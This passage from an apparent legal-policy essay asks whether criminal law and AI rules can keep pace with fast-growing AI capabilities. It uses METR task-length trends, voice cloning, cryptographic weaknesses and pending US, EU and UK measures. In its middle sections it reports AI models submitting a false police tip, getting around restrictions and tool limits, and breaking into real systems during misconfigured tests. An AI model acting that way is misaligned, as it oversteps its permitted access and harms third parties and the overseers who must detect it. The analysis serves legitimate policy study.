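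A fair test of a criminal code would start the same way, with a list of new tools chosen without regard to whether they had caused a legal problem. Bennett Moses's 2007 article describes a suitable procedure, in which a researcher lists the things, activities and relationships that each tool makes possible, asks which of them ought to be restricted, and then compares them with every existing rule and its purpose. She concedes that doing this rigorously might take a professional lifetime. Without such a test, the lags give some idea of how long a legislature may take to close a gap, but not of how likely a new tool is to open one.

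## What the record implies for AI capabilities nobody has foreseen

Legislatures work slowly, and AI tools keep changing in the meantime. The history of patching criminal law tool by tool therefore supports the argument that governments should make some rules for AI before anyone knows what it will be able to do. The argument has three premises.

1. Law has usually followed the first misuse of a new tool by months or years.
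2. AI capabilities change much faster than that.
3. Some harms are too large or too sudden for a later amendment to help.

If all three are true, a government that waits for each misuse before acting will sometimes act too late. This does not mean that most new abilities need a new law, or that any particular rule made in advance would work.

### Lags and general crimes

The ten lags compared earlier, which range from six weeks to almost nineteen years, support the first premise. So do the median lags in the analysis of AI rules, which were 10.2 months in China and at least 32.1 months in the EU.

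But a lag harms people only where the law has a gap, and older general crimes seem to cover most misuse of new tools, as Illinois theft law covered the theft of the aeroplane in *McBoyle*. So the first premise holds only in a weaker form: when a gap opens, it usually stays open for months or years.

### Doublings during a lag

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the horizon's doubling time at about 3.6 months and the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours.

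With a doubling time of 3.6 months, task length grows by a factor of 2^(n/3.6) over a lag of n months.

| Lag | Months | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking law, Philippines | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.3 times |
| AI rules, China (median) | 10.2 | 2.8 | 7 times |
| AI rules, EU (lower median) | 32.1 | 8.9 | About 480 times |
| Upskirting law, Massachusetts | 43 | 11.9 | About 3,900 times |

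The second calculation for China, which gave a median of 31 months, would raise the country's figure to 8.6 doublings. These numbers are not forecasts, since nobody knows whether the trend will last that long. Multiplying 27 hours by 480 gives a task that would take one person more than six working years.

The doubling time seems fairly secure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the calculation. A 10% change would put the EU's lag between 8.1 and 9.9 doublings. The horizons are less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor would not change the doubling time. But METR may have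 timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could change it, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

Progress may also be speeding up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a separate METR report on Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR found that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to research.

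It is harder to say what a doubling means, because the 8.9 doublings are not equal steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more generally that no measure of AI improvement has a unit that, like a degree Celsius, always stands for the same amount.

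Another objection is that tests with checkable answers overstate the models' abilities. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared an extrapolation of METR's trend with figures OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolation gave a time horizon of 26.7 hours for 1 September 2026. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies real horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. METR's own results also show a weakness in judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

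These criticisms are good reasons not to treat "480 times" as a measure of anything outside METR's tests, but they weaken the second premise much less. Even if useful abilities doubled only once a year, they would double 2.7 times during the EU's lag, growing more than sixfold.

### What task length shows about legal need

Copying salary records from someone else's server is the same crime whether the job would take a skilled person one hour or 27. The maximum task length for a model can therefore double several times without creating any gap in the law. But even a very short task can lead to new legislation, as when the Korean bot that made a sexual image of a woman within seconds helped to cause a national scandal and another amendment.

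As AI systems complete longer tasks, people without much skill can commit crimes that used to require it, so the police may have more offenders to deal with under the same offences. Prosecutors will also find it harder to prove that a user intended a particular step, because someone who types one sentence and receives a day's work has seen almost none of the steps. METR's trend is therefore better evidence that fault will become harder to prove than that the list of forbidden acts will have gaps.

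### Harms that cannot wait

A law passed in response to a harmful event protects only later victims, so it helps very little when the first event does most of the damage, as the ILOVEYOU worm did in 2000.

Sceptics of early legislation can accept this and still doubt that anyone can write a good rule for a harm they have never seen. Congress correctly predicted computer-generated abuse images in 1996, but its ban led to an adverse precedent that still binds prosecutors. The EU's 2021 proposal for an AI Act classified systems mainly by their intended use, which suited a program for screening job applicants but not a general-purpose model.

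Both cases are evidence against drafting a law around a predicted ability. They are weaker evidence against duties to test a model, keep records or report accidents, because those duties can be useful even if the prediction is wrong. Another criminal offence would probably add little, because someone who causes serious damage through a computer in Britain already faces up to life in prison, and a new offence that mentions AI would not stop a person undeterred by that penalty.

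### Voice cloning, a new means to an old wrong

Suppose a man copies a student's voice from an online video, phones her father and asks in her voice for bail money. In England this is fraud under the Fraud Act 2006, which covers anyone who dishonestly makes a false representation to gain something or cause a loss. The Act does not specify a method, and he is guilty even if the father hangs up.

The same offence applies if he plays the cloned voice to a bank's automated identity check. Older English deception offences required that a person be deceived, but the 2006 Act expressly covers false representations submitted to machines. Similarly, a 1991 American statute restricts phone calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice", and in February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that this includes voices cloned with AI.

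The record is a good guide to abilities of this kind. It suggests that a general offence will cover the main harm and that any gaps will appear in less central cases, where the drafters assumed something about the act. For example, the English sharing offence and the Take It Down Act cover images, so a man who makes a fake audio recording of his former girlfriend having sex and sends it to her friends would probably fall outside both. Prosecutors might be able to use laws on harassment or malicious communications. Legislators could close the gap by extending the wording to sound, either now or if such recordings become common.

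### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a police website, PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved killing, though it had none. Anthropic had assigned the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives.

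Pennsylvania has an offence that seems to fit. It is a misdemeanour to pretend to give the police information about a crime while knowing that one has none.

| What prosecutors have to prove | Human hoaxer | The tip of 18 July |
|---|---|---|
| A person or company committed the act | Yes | Doubtful, because no employee wrote or approved the tip |
| The act was pretending to give the police information about an offence | Yes | Arguably, although the tip stopped at the spam filter |
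| The accused knew there was no information to give | Yes | No, because nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip |

The model is not a legal person, so the only possible defendants are the company and its staff. A prosecutor could argue that Anthropic acted through Claude, as David Lennon acted through the program that sent half a million emails. But Lennon chose the victim and wanted the result, whereas Anthropic's staff did not choose the website or the form.

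The second element is easier. The form invited the public to give the police information, and the model submitted the form as if it were a member of the public. If a court held that a tip caught by a spam filter never reached the police, the prosecution could rely on attempt instead, but it would then have to prove intent.

The case fails on the third element. Landymore (2026) reports in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* that Anthropic learned of the tip on 28 September. The criminal law has no rule that treats a program's output as a company's knowledge, so even if the model's output showed signs that it had made the story up, that would not establish what Anthropic knew.

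Pennsylvania could amend the offence to cover anyone who "causes an AI system" to submit a false tip. That would remove the doubt about the first element but would not change the third. Anthropic could be convicted only if the legislature also lowered the fault element, for instance to recklessness, and prosecutors proved that staff knew of the risk on 18 July and ignored it. Removing the fault element would make people criminally liable when their AI assistants fill in a form wrongly. In Europe, it could also conflict with the "mental link" that the European Court of Human Rights required in *Yasak*.

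The tip was one of several such acts. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

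A person who deliberately did the first or third could face prosecution for hacking. The company said that the cases had minimal real-world impact, that it had notified the agencies involved and that it was changing how it trains its models. It attributes most of the cases to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it should stop.

More serious incidents raise the same difficulty about fault. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests of Claude's hacking skills in which the models broke into the systems of real companies or organisations. The instructions described each test as a simulation without internet access, but the tests were misconfigured. The British offence of unauthorised access requires the accused to know that the access is unauthorised, and the staff running these tests believed there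 was no real system to enter.

The Philadelphia police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable, which is a complaint about how Anthropic supervised its model. They did not ask for a new criminal offense. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, although Landymore gives the date as 8 October. If the earlier date is right, the delay was 81 days, and nobody at the company noticed the tip for the first 72. A law requiring prompt reports after discovery could have shortened the delay by at most nine days.

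A duty to detect such acts would do more, but compliance would be expensive. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of model activity for the hacking incidents and missed a batch that contained the fourth incident. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. A regulator would have to decide how thorough such a search must be and how far to trust one model's review of another's activity.

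### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

The record is least useful for capabilities that could cause severe harm in a single incident, with no earlier, smaller cases to learn from. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. According to Anthropic (2026), the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies named no algorithm, withheld their methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

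Existing criminal law already covers the misuse of a weakness in encryption. Anyone who used one to read bank records would be guilty of unauthorised access, and probably of fraud if they took money, whatever mathematics they had used. Finding the weakness is not a crime, and making it one would be foolish, because cryptographers learn whether a system is safe by trying to break it. But if a working attack became public before hospitals and banks had replaced their systems, criminals could break into those systems and decrypt messages they had intercepted years earlier, and punishing them would not make the information secret again.

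The danger was smaller because a replacement already existed, not because of any criminal law. In 2024 the US standards agency, NIST, published its first post-quantum standards, which are meant to protect data against future quantum computers. They rest on different mathematics and do not share the newly found weaknesses, so a defence built against quantum computers also works against a danger its designers had not predicted. Installing it still takes time. Both companies now plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

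The companies also looked for the weaknesses before release and told the US government. No statute plainly required them to report such a discovery, so the public depended on their willingness to report it. The next discovery may come from a laboratory that prefers to sell it or give it to a hostile government. The companies acknowledged that "American labs are not the only research labs".

Secrecy caused its own problems. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the NSA alone called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the government and the companies coordinated their statements after conflicting warnings unsettled markets. Bitcoin owners still could not tell whether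 the mathematics behind their signatures was affected. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) objects that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. That description is fair, but publishing the details before the replacement is in place would be worse.

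### Rules that do not name the ability

A rule for unforeseen abilities has to depend on something other than the ability itself, such as the size of a model, its release or the harm it causes. The table applies the main existing and proposed rules to the two AI cases above. Several answers are judgements about wording that no court has tested.

| Measure | What it depends on | False police tip | Cryptographic weaknesses | Status in early December 2026 |
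|---|---|---|---|---|
| British power over AI services | Content or conduct that is already criminal | No | No | Enacted in April; new duties need regulations |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Model size and "systemic risk" | Unlikely | Probably, before a release in the EU | Enforceable since August |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Model size and catastrophic risk | No | Partly, through the company's own safety plan | California's in force; New York's due in January 2027 |
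| US pre-release access | The release of a leading model | No | Yes, if officials test for them | Operating, with its terms unpublished |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | No | Yes, if officials test for them | Senate proposal |
| FRONTIER Act | A regulator's evaluation | No | Yes, if officials test for them | House proposal |
| SAFE AI Act | Evaluators inside companies; harm to others | Yes, through liability | Yes, if evaluators see the work | Discussion draft |

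Britain's Crime and Policing Act lets a minister extend the Online Safety Act to "AI services", meaning any internet service that can produce AI-generated content. The power is meant to close a loophole. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) explains that the Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot if its users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search several websites or databases, and it does not generate pornography.

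Ministers can therefore cover a new kind of chatbot without naming what it does. But the power concerns illegal content and the use of AI services to commit or facilitate "priority" offences, so Parliament must already have made the conduct a crime. The power would not cover an AI ability that harms people in a wholly new way. Critics of such clauses, often called Henry VIII powers, object that they let a minister rewrite an Act with much less scrutiny than a bill receives. Ministers may also leave a power unused, as they did for months with the power to bring the deepfake offence into force.

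The EU's AI Act takes a broader approach. Companies whose general-purpose models pose a systemic risk must test the models, reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The law presumes such a risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. By contrast, the Act's rule on marking AI-generated content names a specific ability, because its drafters already knew that AI could produce convincing fakes. *The Deadline* says the EU began enforcing that rule on 2 August 2026.

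Businesses often warn that such duties will delay new products. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or prevented releases, though data protection law seems to have delayed or prevented some, particularly of tools that handle images, sound and live video. The finding about the Act is only weak reassurance, because its duties on general-purpose models applied for only ten months of the period studied, and regulators could not yet enforce them.

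California and New York require less. Both make developers of the most advanced models write and follow a safety plan and report critical incidents, according to *Simple summary of AI Safety laws*. Fines go up to $1 million in California and $3 million in New York, compared with €15 million or 3% of turnover in the EU. California defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, which is far more harm than a false tip in a spam folder causes.

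These laws passed partly because they required little. The American think tank CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, finds that state bills matching what companies already did became law while stricter ones failed. A law that copies existing practice can still be useful, since it stops a company from quietly dropping its promises. But the company largely decides what its plan contains, and outsiders have few ways to judge whether the plan works. *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape* contrasts this with banking, where the Basel Accords translated the goal of keeping banks safe into numbers that auditors can check. It suggests tracking figures such as incidents per hour of use and the speed of investigations.

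Rules that depend on size can also miss problems with smaller models. California's law applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the false tip came from the Haiku line, the smallest of Anthropic's main model families. Better methods may also let a small model do next year what only a large one can do now.

The US federal government examines some AI models before public release. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement in which companies would give the government access to models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result amounts to licensing. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, and OpenAI limited the release of another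 model at the government's request.

The great advantage of deciding case by case is that officials can respond to an ability nobody predicted. They can also find out about it before any member of the public has used it. But companies lose fair warning. In early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), the government was still refusing to publish details of the framework. A company cannot tell in advance what will lead officials to block a model, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat rivals equally. The legality principle does not apply in full because nobody goes to prison under such a decision, but Holmes's demand for language that "the common world will understand" is still a good standard.

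Members of Congress have made three proposals to write the system into law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate frontier models and block dangerous ones, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None was law on 4 December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding safety standards, which makes it easier to comply with and leaves more to the regulator's judgement. Approval before release would not have prevented the false tip, because Haiku 4.5 was already on the market. It would not have prevented the break-ins either, because they happened during testing.

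The SAFE AI Act comes closest to covering both cases. It would put government evaluators inside companies, where they could learn of a discovery like the cryptographic one before release. It would also make developers liable when their models unintentionally harm other people. A victim would not have to prove that anyone at the company intended the harm or knew of it, which avoids the difficulty over the fault element. The Philadelphia police might still recover little, since the tip cost them almost nothing. Companies could object to paying for acts they had tried hard to prevent, but the law has long treated keepers of dangerous animals in much the same way.

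The draft would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would not start until 18 months after enactment, long enough for five doublings at the rate METR currently measures.
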